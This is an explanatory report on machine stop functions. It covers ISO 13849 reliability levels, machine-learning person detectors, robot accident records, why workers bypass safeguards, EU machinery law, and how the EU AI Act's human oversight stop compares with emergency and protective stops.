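| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

For PL d, the upper limit of 10⁻⁶ means one failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. The lower limit of 10⁻⁷ means one failure in about 1,140 years.

These are averages over many machines, so any one robot's stop could fail dangerously in less than 114 years. Over 20 years of continuous running, a stop at the worse end of PL d has about a 16% chance of failing dangerously at least once, and one at the better end about 2%. A company with 1,000 such robots should expect between one and nine dangerous failures a year. Most would probably injure nobody, because an injury also requires someone to come near the robot before the company finds the fault.

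The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor, and designers normally add up the failure rates of its parts. If the scanner contributes 3 × 10⁻⁷, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the drive 4 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is PL d. Adding a brake with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ raises the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c, even though each part would reach PL d on its own.

The reliability level a stop needs depends on the risk. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a German guide to the standard, describes three questions that determine the level: whether the injury could be permanent, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long (for example, more than once every 15 minutes), and whether they could still avoid the accident, perhaps because the machine moves slowly. The required level is lower if people could get out of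 the way, whereas the distance formula makes no allowance for this.

### Two channels and a welded contact

Better parts make a stop more reliable, but for most designs the standard caps the average time to a dangerous failure at 100 years per channel. A channel is one complete path from sensor to motor. At the cap, a channel has 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, slightly too many for PL d, so a single channel without self-tests cannot get beyond PL c. Regular self-tests can raise a single channel to PL d, but many designers add a second channel that can stop the machine on its own.

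Suppose the gate of a robot cell has two switches, and two contactors in series feed the robot's motors. Opening either contactor cuts power to the motors.

1. A surge of current welds the contacts of the first contactor together. The robot keeps working and nobody notices.
2. A worker opens the gate, and the safety controller tells both contactors to open. The first stays closed, but the second opens and the arm stops.
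3. The worker leaves, closes the gate and presses the reset button. The controller now checks a small auxiliary contact on each contactor. A mechanical link connects it to the main contacts, so on the first contactor it cannot return to its rest position.
4. The controller refuses to restart the robot until someone replaces the contactor.

Without the check in step 3, the robot would start again with only one working contactor. If that one also welded a few months later, opening the gate would no longer stop the arm.

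To estimate roughly how much the check adds, suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, the circuit stays in use for 20 years, and 2% of failures disable both channels at once. The standard's simplified method also uses 20 years and 2%.

| Stop circuit | Dangerous failures per hour | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | PL b |
| Two channels, no fault detection | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c |
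| Two channels, every single fault found within a day | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |

The second channel cuts the failure rate to roughly a third, and fault detection then cuts it about eighteenfold. Real self-tests miss some faults. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you* (2023) defines diagnostic coverage (DC) as the dangerous failures that the tests can detect, *λ*DD, divided by all dangerous failures, *λ*D:

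DC = *λ*DD / *λ*D

ISO 13849-1 sorts designs into five categories, B and 1 through 4. In Categories 3 and 4, a single fault must not disable the safety function. Category 4 also requires diagnostic coverage of about 99% and protection against faults that build up undetected.

The tests must also happen often enough. If the gate opens only once a year, a welded contactor can go unnoticed for most of that year. Valves that stay in one position can also develop faults, because seals can swell and dirt can settle. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) suggests switching such valves regularly, for example at least every eight hours.

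Almost all of the remaining failure rate in the last row of the table comes from events that disable both channels together, such as overheating, dirt or a short circuit. The standard lists eight typical measures against such events and assigns points to each. A design with two channels, or with one channel and self-tests, must score at least 65 out of 100.

Neither a second channel nor a self-test will correct a mistake in the design. If an engineer sets a scanner's field 20 cm too short, both channels will work as designed and still stop the machine too late. Engineers call this a systematic failure, a category that also includes most software errors. DGUV warns that even the best failure figures don't help if the design has overlooked something fundamental. It has found that building the two channels differently helps, because they are then less likely to share a mistake.

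The simplified method also assumes that parts fail at a constant rate, which is only an approximation for parts that wear out. In 2026 ISO published a technical report with more detailed formulas for one- and two-channel designs.

### What changed for robots in 2025

The 2011 robot standards generally required PL d and Category 3 for safety-related control functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO 10218:2025 largely drops this blanket rule. An annex to its second part lists the safety functions of a robot application, each with a default level. The default is PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop, an enabling switch and the speed limit for manual mode.

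An emergency stop is therefore allowed to fail up to three times as often as a protective stop. This fits its role as a backup, but the emergency stop button may be the only protection against a danger nobody foresaw.

A designer can depart from the defaults after a more thorough risk assessment, which also means more paperwork. Markus Bechtel, an engineer at the sensor maker SICK, says in the company's *More safety for humans and machines* (2025) that the standard provides tables for judging how severe an injury could be, how exposed people are, how likely the event is and whether they could avoid it. This lets an integrator spend money where the risk is highest. It also leaves more room for disagreement between integrators, for example about whether a worker could step aside in time.

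The new standard also has a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. IBF Solutions reports that the controls of these robots usually need only PL b. The vast majority of industrial robots fall into the other class.

### What Annex III requires of control systems

Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, faults in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. The same applies to reasonably foreseeable human errors and, where the risks make this appropriate, foreseeable malicious attacks by third parties. The section sets no failure rates, and no circuit can meet the rule perfectly, so manufacturers can use the performance levels to show that they have reduced the risk far enough.

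Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once a person or device has given the stop command. If the software that plans a robot arm's path freezes just after a scanner signals a stop, the arm must still stop. It must also stop if the software is working but has calculated that finishing the movement would save time.

The section also requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". For example, a robot may learn a better way to grip a box, but it may not learn to shrink the field its scanner monitors so that it is interrupted less often. The wording seems to allow changes that cannot create a hazard, such as learning to slow down earlier.

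Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. Where their software carries out a safety function, they must be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. An authority that asks about a near miss 13 months later may therefore find that the data no longer exist. For safety software in general, a log of interventions and new versions must cover five years after each upload. Both records serve only to prove conformity to an authority that gives reasons for its request.

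### Safety functions that use machine learning

A camera with a trained neural network can look for people, whereas a laser scanner measures only distances in a plane. If the network's output stops or slows the robot, the network is part of a safety function and may be subject to stricter rules under the Regulation than an ordinary scanner.

A notified body must take part in assessing the six categories of product listed in Annex I, Part A, even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard. The categories include vehicle servicing lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. Item 5 covers safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Item 6 covers machines with such systems built in, if the systems have not been sold separately. For item 6, the notified body has to assess only the machine-learning system, not other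 parts such as a robot's gripper.

Products belong in Part A if they present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one of four conditions. Two of the conditions, a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, fit machine learning well. The other two concern recurring serious accidents and repeated misuse of existing standards.

It is less clear whether items 5 and 6 cover a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer could argue that a network with fixed settings does not evolve and is just another device for detecting people, which would put it in Part B. The classification may make little practical difference for now because, as with laser scanners, self-assessment under Part B depends on harmonised standards, and there are no established ones for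 machine learning in safety functions.

### Why failure rates do not describe a vision model's errors

A contactor's failure rate is useful because contacts weld at more or less random times, and experience with thousands of contactors shows how often. A vision model can fail even when every component works. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a camera in the dark, whose software reports with high confidence that nobody is there. The software will make this error every time the light goes out, rather than at random times.

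The error rate therefore depends on the workplace as well as the product. A model that tends to miss people who crouch in dark clothing may work for a year in a cell where everyone wears orange. If the company then switches to black uniforms, the model might miss someone several times in one day. A self-test of the camera's electronics would find no fault, because nothing in the camera has broken.

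A second channel also helps less here, because two cameras running the same model may both miss the same crouching person. Different models or sensors are less likely to fail together, but an engineer needs evidence of how often they do. The 2% in the contactor example was an assumption about electrical circuits, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for two neural networks trained on similar pictures.

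Proving reliability by testing alone is slow. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours of testing without a single failure. That takes about 342 years with one camera, or four months with 1,000 cameras. The result would still apply only to lighting, clothing and postures like those in the test.

Hauke and colleagues describe several ways to reduce these errors. For simple tasks, engineers can choose a model that people can understand and check. They can also use training methods that make a model less sensitive to unusual pictures. But the guide concludes that engineers often cannot yet measure the effect of such methods well enough, so they are not enough on their own for a rigorous safety case.

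The guide's other approach is to monitor the model while it runs. In the dark room example, an ordinary brightness sensor could detect when there is too little light for the camera's answer to be reliable. The system could then switch to a conventional detector, or put the robot in a safe state and ask a person to check. This works well for darkness because engineers know about it in advance and can measure it easily. It would not help with a posture that nobody thought to include in the training pictures.

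### A test of four person detectors

Some of these problems appear in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, by David Bricher and Andreas Müller. They used a depth camera to watch a person working beside a robot arm that tightened three screws on an engine block. When the person came too close, the system slowed the arm from up to 1.6 m/s to between 0.05 and 0.20 m/s, depending on which body part the arm might hit.

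They compared four kinds of model. The first draws a box around the person, the second traces the person's outline, the third estimates the positions of the joints, and the fourth identifies each body part.

| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Allowance for depth error | Average cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 370 ms | 592 mm | 399 mm | 24.84 s |
| Outline | 559 ms | 894 mm | 334 mm | 25.60 s |
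| Joints | 305 ms | 488 mm | 206 mm | 22.81 s |
| Body parts | 812 ms | 1,299 mm | 151 mm | 22.78 s |
| Laser scanner | not given | not given | not given | 26.98 s |

Without any system to detect people, the arm always had to move slowly and took 35.08 seconds. The best camera method was about 16% faster than the laser scanner, even though it had the longest delay. Bricher and Müller attribute the gain to the scanner's large allowance for people reaching in before it detects them.

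The safety results were weaker. The software did not detect people in some poses, and it had trouble with partly hidden bodies and with the outstretched arms of people sitting far from the camera. The depth error for some body parts exceeded half a metre at 6 metres from the camera, so the calculated distances apply only at closer range. The longest delays come from five minutes of measurement per method, and a longer test might have found longer ones.

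The distance calculation also leaves out most of the robot's own movement. It omits the braking distance, because the system slows the arm instead of stopping it, and it counts only 3 milliseconds of travel before the arm slows. During the delay, an arm moving towards the person at 1.6 m/s could travel as far as the person does, up to its reach of about a metre. Including this movement in the separation formula would increase the required distances and probably reduce the time saved.

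Bricher and Müller call their work a feasibility study and say the system is not certified or ready for use. The study involved one person, one task and ten runs per method. They suggest using the share of failed detections to help estimate the reliability figures in ISO 13849-1, but that share depends on the poses they chose to test. The models they used date from the 2010s. Newer ones are probably faster and more accurate, but their makers would still have to show how often the models miss someone in a particular factory.

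### International rules for AI in safety functions

The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function. As Hauke and colleagues explain, level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI that engineers use to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the AI has no effect on safety. A camera that decides when to stop a robot belongs to level A. The network described earlier, which chooses a robot's next task, would probably be level C, because a bad choice causes more slowdowns but does not disable them.

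The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no adequate set of methods was known when the report came out. A deep network for detecting people probably falls into Class II at best, since there is often no fully interpretable model for complex image recognition.

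At levels A to C, the scheme allows learning only during development, and learning in service is possible only at level D. A detector that kept retraining itself on the factory floor would therefore fall outside the scheme, even if each update seemed to improve it.

A technical report sets no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. In October 2025, Hauke and colleagues did not expect it before the end of 2026. Until such a specification exists, notified bodies have to decide largely for themselves what evidence is enough, and two of them could reach different conclusions about the same camera.

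### Whether to certify such detectors

Supporters of certification can point out that conventional sensors also miss people, such as someone leaning over the field of a scanner mounted near the floor. A depth camera might detect that person's outstretched arm, which could save space and time. A notified body would also assess more than the neural network, and could require a brightness sensor, a conventional detector as a fallback and limits on where the product may be used.

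The main objection is that nobody can list all the postures, clothes and shadows in which a neural network will miss a person, whereas a scanner's blind spots are known. An integrator can calculate, for example, how far someone can lean over the scanner's field. A certificate also covers only the version that the notified body examined. If the manufacturer retrains the network to fix one error, the new version may miss people whom the old one detected, so much of the testing has to start again.

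The strength of this objection depends on what the detector is allowed to do. Suppose a cell keeps its laser scanner at the full distance and the camera can only trigger additional stops, for example when someone reaches over the scanner's field. If the camera misses that person, they are no worse off than they would be without the camera. A notified body could reasonably approve this arrangement on fairly modest evidence.

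But most of the time savings come from letting the robot keep moving where a scanner would have slowed it. As with the thermal camera described earlier, safety then depends on the camera being right. There would need to be evidence that the camera's reliability is comparable to PL d, the performance level that robot standards expect of a protective stop. The 2025 study does not provide that evidence, and there is not yet an agreed method for producing it.

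## Accidents, defeated safeguards and unwanted stops

A protective stop does little for someone who has switched it off or is already working inside the fence. Many recorded robot deaths happened during repairs, cleaning and fault-finding, when people are most likely to be in either situation.

### Deaths and injuries on record

American injury statistics have had no separate code for robots, so researchers search written accident descriptions for words such as "robot". *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) applies this method to a federal census of work deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the reports that employers send to OSHA after severe injuries. *Critical Hazard Factors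 in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) uses South Korean government accident records.

| Study | Place and period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths |
| Sanders and colleagues | United States, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents with severe injuries |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 compensation claims |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents that injured operators |

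In 32 of the 41 American deaths, the robot struck or crushed the person while moving under its own power. In Korea, 52% of the accidents trapped or crushed someone and another 36% were collisions. Among the severe American injuries, stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mostly fractured legs and feet.

The Ohio claims are milder, and 85% involved no more than a week off work. Almost a third were for overexertion, falls, slips or trips, which a stop would rarely prevent. In 19% of the claims, the robot had no power at the time.

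All these counts depend on what the researchers regard as a robot. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier figure of 61 American deaths between 1992 and 2015, from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Layne, who worked at NIOSH, found 41 in a period two years longer. He thinks his search missed some deaths because it relied on a short list of keywords and some descriptions gave little detail.

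#### Counts without rates

None of the four studies measures how many hours people spent near robots, so they cannot show how dangerous that work is. The American deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while annual worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, though worldwide installations are only a rough guide to the number of robots in American factories.

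Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, but they had no reliable employee numbers to calculate rates. A fall in factory employment, or more large companies insuring themselves, would also have reduced claims. Lee and colleagues report that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but Korea is also one of the heaviest users of industrial robots.

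The records also leave out the accidents that stops prevented. If a scanner halts an arm and the person walks away unhurt, nobody files a claim. The robot's controller may log the stop, but the log doesn't show whether the arm would have hit anyone. Two factories with one injury each look the same in these statistics, even if one had ten successful protective stops and the other had 10,000.

### Maintenance and fault clearing

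At least 24 of the 41 American deaths (59%) happened during maintenance. The descriptions specify the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The true share of deaths during maintenance may be higher, because the older descriptions are short. For 2005–2017, when the descriptions were more detailed, the share was 73%.

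In Korea, 43% of accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was operating, but Lee and colleagues say these also involved abnormal jobs. Typical examples were removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, checking products, and dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. None of the studies gives a separate figure for teaching, in which a technician programs the robot by moving it through its task.

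The estimated risk of an hour of maintenance depends on how much of people's time near robots it takes up. If maintenance took up 5% of the time that Americans spent near robots, an hour of it would be about 27 times as likely to end in a death as an hour of other work. If it took up half the time, the ratio would be only 1.4. The share is probably closer to 5% for a typical cell, where a fence keeps out everyone except maintenance workers, but nobody has measured it.

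Opening the gate of a robot's cell stops the robot, but a technician who goes inside may still be in danger. She may need to see the robot move to find out why it keeps dropping boxes. Even if it can stay still while she works, someone may restart it.

#### Behaviour or design

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which someone entered or reached into a dangerous place. They trace this behaviour to causes such as heavy workloads, tight deadlines and fatigue. For example, workers corrected errors without fully stopping the robot when the task was routine and a deadline was close.

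The category is weaker evidence about the workers than it seems. A working interlock or light curtain should stop a robot when someone enters its area, so in many of these cases the safeguard must have been missing, bypassed, suspended for the task or badly placed. An investigator could reasonably have classified some of these cases as design failures, but the published figures do not divide them that way.

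Lee and colleagues also examined three risk assessments from Korean electronics manufacturers. One covered a cell in which operators loaded and unloaded camera modules less than 2 metres from a robot, with no barrier. The assessment found 27 hazards, almost all mechanical or electrical, and concluded that 20 needed immediate measures "such as proper personal protective equipment", which comes last in the European order of measures. None of the three assessments considered stress or how the company organised the work, so none would have identified a deadline as a reason for someone to reach past a moving arm.

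### What happened in individual cases

The first known death caused by a robot in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979. A robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes. After the blow, an emergency stop button would have helped him only if he could reach it himself. A sensor that detected him in the arm's path could have stopped the robot even with nobody else there.

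In 1984, a die-cast operator in Michigan entered a robot's cell without shutting down or locking off the power, and the robot pinned him against a safety pole, according to Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019). In 2001, another Michigan worker died when an injection moulding machine cycled automatically. He was on top of the robot looking for maintenance tools, according to Layne, or had put his head beneath it to look into the machine, according to Claims Journal. In both accounts, the machine could still start its next cycle while he was within its reach.

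#### A vehicle that started again

A Washington State investigation published in 2018 covered an accident in which a laser-guided driverless forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was trying to remove a piece of debris from it. Business Insurance appears to describe the same accident, and says that a piece of plastic had interfered with the forklift's operation.

The vehicle had stopped, but nothing kept it from moving again. If the plastic had stopped the vehicle by covering a sensor, removing it may also have allowed the vehicle to continue. The accident would then resemble OSHA's case of the worker who cleaned a reflector. Pressing an emergency stop before reaching in would probably have kept the vehicle still, although locking off the power is safer. Claims Journal lists NIOSH's advice to follow the manufacturer's safety instructions and to consider using a spotter. A spotter can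 warn the worker or press a button, but reacts no faster than anyone else.

#### A robot from the next section

In July 2015, a robot killed a maintenance technician at the Ventra Ionia car parts plant in Michigan. According to her husband's 2017 lawsuit, she was working in one section of a production line when a robot from the neighbouring section entered, tried to put a trailer hitch part into a fixture and crushed her head. He alleged that safety doors separated the sections and that the robot should never have been able to cross.

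If that account is right, stopping the robots in her own section was not enough. The door she used also needed to stop every other robot that could reach her, or a fixed barrier needed to block the neighbouring arm. Designers also have to decide which machines an emergency stop button should halt, but a door must stop the right machines before anyone notices a danger.

#### A robot under test

In November 2023, a robotics company employee was checking a sensor on a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets at a produce distribution centre in South Korea. The robot's arm gripped him and pushed him against a conveyor, crushing his face and chest. Early news reports said the robot had mistaken him for a box, and police said they would investigate the site's safety managers for possible negligence.

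A sensor that detects boxes is part of the robot's production controls. Even if it misidentifies a person as a box, a separate safety function should keep the arm from moving while the person is within reach. However, technicians may have suspended that function while testing the robot, or not yet put it into service. Reduced speed and an enabling switch are meant to protect people during testing.

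### The complaint against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in a dispute that concerns the emergency stop. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

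According to Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), the complaint alleges that Figure removed or downgraded safety features, including a certification for the emergency stop. It also alleges that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers or reliable emergency stop controls. According to a law firm's summary, DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Gruendel had recommended in writing that the company keep a certified emergency stop.

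A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". No trial had tested the claims by December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

Losing a certification would leave the company with less evidence that the button works reliably, though the button could still work. A working button might not have helped much in the most serious incident that Kalil describes. A malfunctioning robot allegedly hit a steel refrigerator hard enough to leave a gash about 6 mm deep, narrowly missing an employee. For such a sudden movement, the more important allegation is that the robots lacked the reliable presence sensing they needed to stop automatically for a person.

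### Why people bypass safeguards

The fullest survey of bypassing is still the one German accident insurers published in 2006. It estimated that about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed, permanently or occasionally. The estimate comes from questionnaires, so it is less reliable than one based on inspections would be, and it covers metalworking machines in general. Bypassing may be much less common on robots in modern cells, or just harder to detect.

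Some gate switches are easy to bypass because they respond to any magnet of the right strength. A worker can tape a spare magnet to the switch and leave the gate open, and the controller still receives the signal for a closed gate. Its self-tests may find nothing wrong because every component is working, but the performance level calculated for the stop no longer reflects how well a person in the cell is protected.

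People usually defeat safeguards to make a job easier or quicker. For example, a setter may need to see where a tool touches the metal, but a scratched window or coolant may block the view. Opening the guard stops the spindle, so the setter can't get a clear view of the tool while it is moving. Other common reasons are working more precisely, hearing the machine better and avoiding interruptions.

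#### How unwanted stops add up

Suppose a light curtain stops a robot 20 times in an eight-hour shift, and each stop lasts 90 seconds. The robot cell loses half an hour, or about 6% of the shift. Suppose also that only one stop in 10,000 prevents an injury. At one shift a day and 220 working days a year, that would happen about once every two and a quarter years. The light curtain may well be worth the lost time, but the operator deals with the delays every day and may never learn which stop prevented an injury.

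Some unwanted stops happen when nobody is near the robot, because of dust on a sensor or a gate that rattles in its frame. Cleaning, realignment or a better switch can prevent these without making anyone less safe. Others happen because a scanner correctly detects a passer-by who had no intention of going near the arm. These are harder to prevent, because doing so means moving the walkway, fitting the scanner's detection field more closely to the danger or slowing the robot earlier. Making the scanner less sensitive would reduce both kinds of stop, but the scanner could then miss someone who walks into the arm's path.

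Bypassing is therefore partly a design problem. ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks for guards, includes a method for finding the incentives to bypass in advance. The designer lists every task, such as setting up, clearing jams and cleaning, and checks whether people can do it in each operating mode with the safeguards working. The designer also asks whether defeating the interlock would make the task faster or more convenient, or let people see the work better. If a task is impossible without defeating the interlock, people will very probably defeat it, and the designer should change the machine or add a suitable mode.

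If people still have an incentive to bypass a safeguard, the standard calls for measures that make bypassing harder. The designer can hide the switch, mount it out of reach, fix it with screws that are hard to undo, or use an individually coded actuator so that a spare one will not work. The controller can also check that the gate signal changes when it should. For example, if an operator has to open the gate to unload each part, a signal that has not changed after a thousand parts suggests that the switch has been bypassed. These measures cannot stop a determined technician with a wiring diagram, and they do not remove the reason for bypassing.

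### The legal answer

Section 1.4.1 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that guards and protective devices not be easy to bypass or put out of action. They must also obstruct the view of the production process as little as possible. Where possible, workers must be able to change tools and carry out maintenance without removing the guard or disabling the device, with access only to the area where they need to work. The last two requirements are probably as important as the first, because they remove common reasons for bypassing.

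Manufacturers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use that the instructions do not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid responsibility simply by writing "never operate with the gate open" in the manual. If a setter has to watch the tool to do the job and the guard hides it, it is easy to predict that the setter will work with the guard open. It is harder to say whether foreseeable misuse includes rewiring a safety controller. Under the wording "not easy to bypass", a manufacturer could argue that no reasonable design would have prevented the rewiring.

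#### Modes for work with a guard open

Section 1.2.5 offers a legal alternative to taping over the switch. Besides sustained control by the operator and reduced risk, the special mode it allows has to meet conditions that match some of the accidents described above:

- Hazards from linked sequences must be prevented. A robot in the next section must not deliver its part while someone is working at the fixture.
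- Nobody may be able to set off a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors, deliberately or by accident. Cleaning a reflector or pulling plastic off a sensor must not start a movement.
- The operator must be able to control the parts being worked on from the place where the adjustment is made, so that nobody else has to run the robot from a panel across the room.

The mode selector must be lockable in each position, or the manufacturer can restrict certain modes to certain operators, for example with an access code. This prevents a production worker from choosing the setting mode just to keep the gate open. The restriction works less well if everyone on the shift knows the code. A special mode that is too slow for the job also gives people a new reason to bypass the safeguards.

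Annex III is also meant to reduce the need to enter danger zones. Section 1.6.1 requires adjustment and maintenance points to be outside them, and people must be able to do this work while the machine is at a standstill. If a standstill is impossible for technical reasons, they must still be able to do the work safely. For a box-stacking robot, moving a sensor's lens outside the fence could protect the person who cleans it better than adding another stop inside.

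Under a separate directive on work equipment, 2009/104/EC, European employers must maintain machines so that they stay compliant throughout their working life. A manager who knows that a magnet has been taped to a gate switch for months to bypass it can't rely on the manufacturer's CE marking.

American law relies more on removing the power. OSHA's lockout rule generally requires employers to isolate a machine's energy when a worker servicing it must bypass a guard or put part of the body into a danger zone. Minor tasks that are routine, repetitive and integral to production are exempt if other measures protect the worker effectively. Layne also recommends complete shutdown and lockout for non-routine work on traditional industrial robots. Lockout would probably have prevented the Washington forklift death, but a technician who has to watch a robot move to find its fault needs the power on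 for at least part of the job.

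## The stop button in the EU AI Act compared with machinery law

The European Union's AI Act also requires a way for a person to stop a high-risk AI system, although that person may be a recruiter or a loan officer instead of a machine operator. Some high-risk systems are safety components of regulated products such as machines. Others have a use that the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The rules apply to the listed uses from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

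The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a supermarket chain a system for ranking job applicants, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

### What Article 14 requires

Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular where those risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. This aim is broader than that of machinery law, which deals mainly with injuries, because an unfair rejection can breach a person's rights without physically injuring anyone.

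Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the ranking system, a built-in measure might hold back every rejection until a recruiter confirms it. A measure for the deployer might be to have a second recruiter check a sample of rejections each week. If the recruiters are too busy, the built-in measure delays the rejections, but the weekly check may not happen.

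The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
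- intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The last item is a human-operated stop right, a legal requirement that a person be able to interrupt a system. It differs from the power to override an output. A loan officer who approves an applicant the system refused overrides one decision. If the bank discovers that the system has been refusing almost everyone from one district, it needs to stop the system itself. For software that processes applications overnight, a command that cancels the run may be enough, since the stop need not be a physical button.

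The Act adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although this does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. The rule works more like an interlocked gate than a stop button, because the deployer may not act on a match that nobody has verified, whereas a system with a stop button keeps running until someone presses it.

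### The people who oversee the system

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

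Authority may be the hardest of these conditions to meet in practice. A recruiter may be technically able to halt the ranking system on a Friday evening but have to wait until Monday for a manager's permission. The Act lets deployers organise their own staff and resources when carrying out the provider's measures. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. A chart may show who is responsible, but not whether that person is on duty or would notice a problem.

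The AI Act also gives overseers information so that they can weigh the consequences of intervening, whereas ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, aims to spare the person at the button from having to do so. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for mechanisms that help overseers make informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene". This approach suits a disputed loan, which an officer can study for an hour, better than a sudden malfunction.

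### The two laws point by point

The table compares the AI Act's stop with the two kinds of stop in machinery law. The performance levels are the defaults in the 2025 robot standard.

| | Emergency stop | Protective stop | Stop under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Anyone who can reach the control | A safeguard such as a gate switch or scanner | A person whom the deployer has assigned |
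| Time allowed | As quickly as possible, without creating additional risks | Short enough that nobody reaches the danger first | No stated limit |
| Required reliability | PL c by default for robots | PL d by default for robots | No grade for the stop |
| Safe state | The hazardous process has halted without creating new risks | The machine no longer endangers the person | Named but not defined |
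| If a component fails | The fault must not lead to a hazardous situation | The machine must stop or be unable to start | The system must be as resilient as possible |
| Is it a backup? | Yes, to other safeguards | No, it is often the main protection | Partly, but the Act does not specify an automatic stop that it backs up |

#### Who can stop the system

Anyone within reach of a factory's emergency stop can press it, including a visitor or the person in danger. People affected by an AI system usually have no such control. Someone who applies for a job at a supermarket and is instantly rejected may suspect a fault, but only the supermarket's staff can halt the software. The person overseeing the system may therefore know less about the harm than the person it affects, unless the deployer has a way to receive complaints.

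#### Time

Most of the delay can come before anyone touches the stop control. Suppose the ranking system handles 300 applications a day and an update causes it to wrongly reject one in ten applications. If a recruiter reviews the results every five working days, the system will process 1,500 applications and wrongly reject 150 people before the first review. Daily reviews would cut that to 30. A stop button that responds in one second instead of one minute would barely change either number.

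However, some AI decisions are easier to undo than an injury, and the power to reverse an output has no real equivalent once a robot has crushed someone's hand. The supermarket can invite the 150 rejected applicants to apply again, but this may not help them much if it has already filled the jobs.

#### Reliability

Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand, and Article 15 requires them to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. These figures measure how well the system does its job, not how reliably it stops, which is what a performance level measures for a machine. A ranking system could be 98% accurate and still have a stop command that leaves half its processes running.

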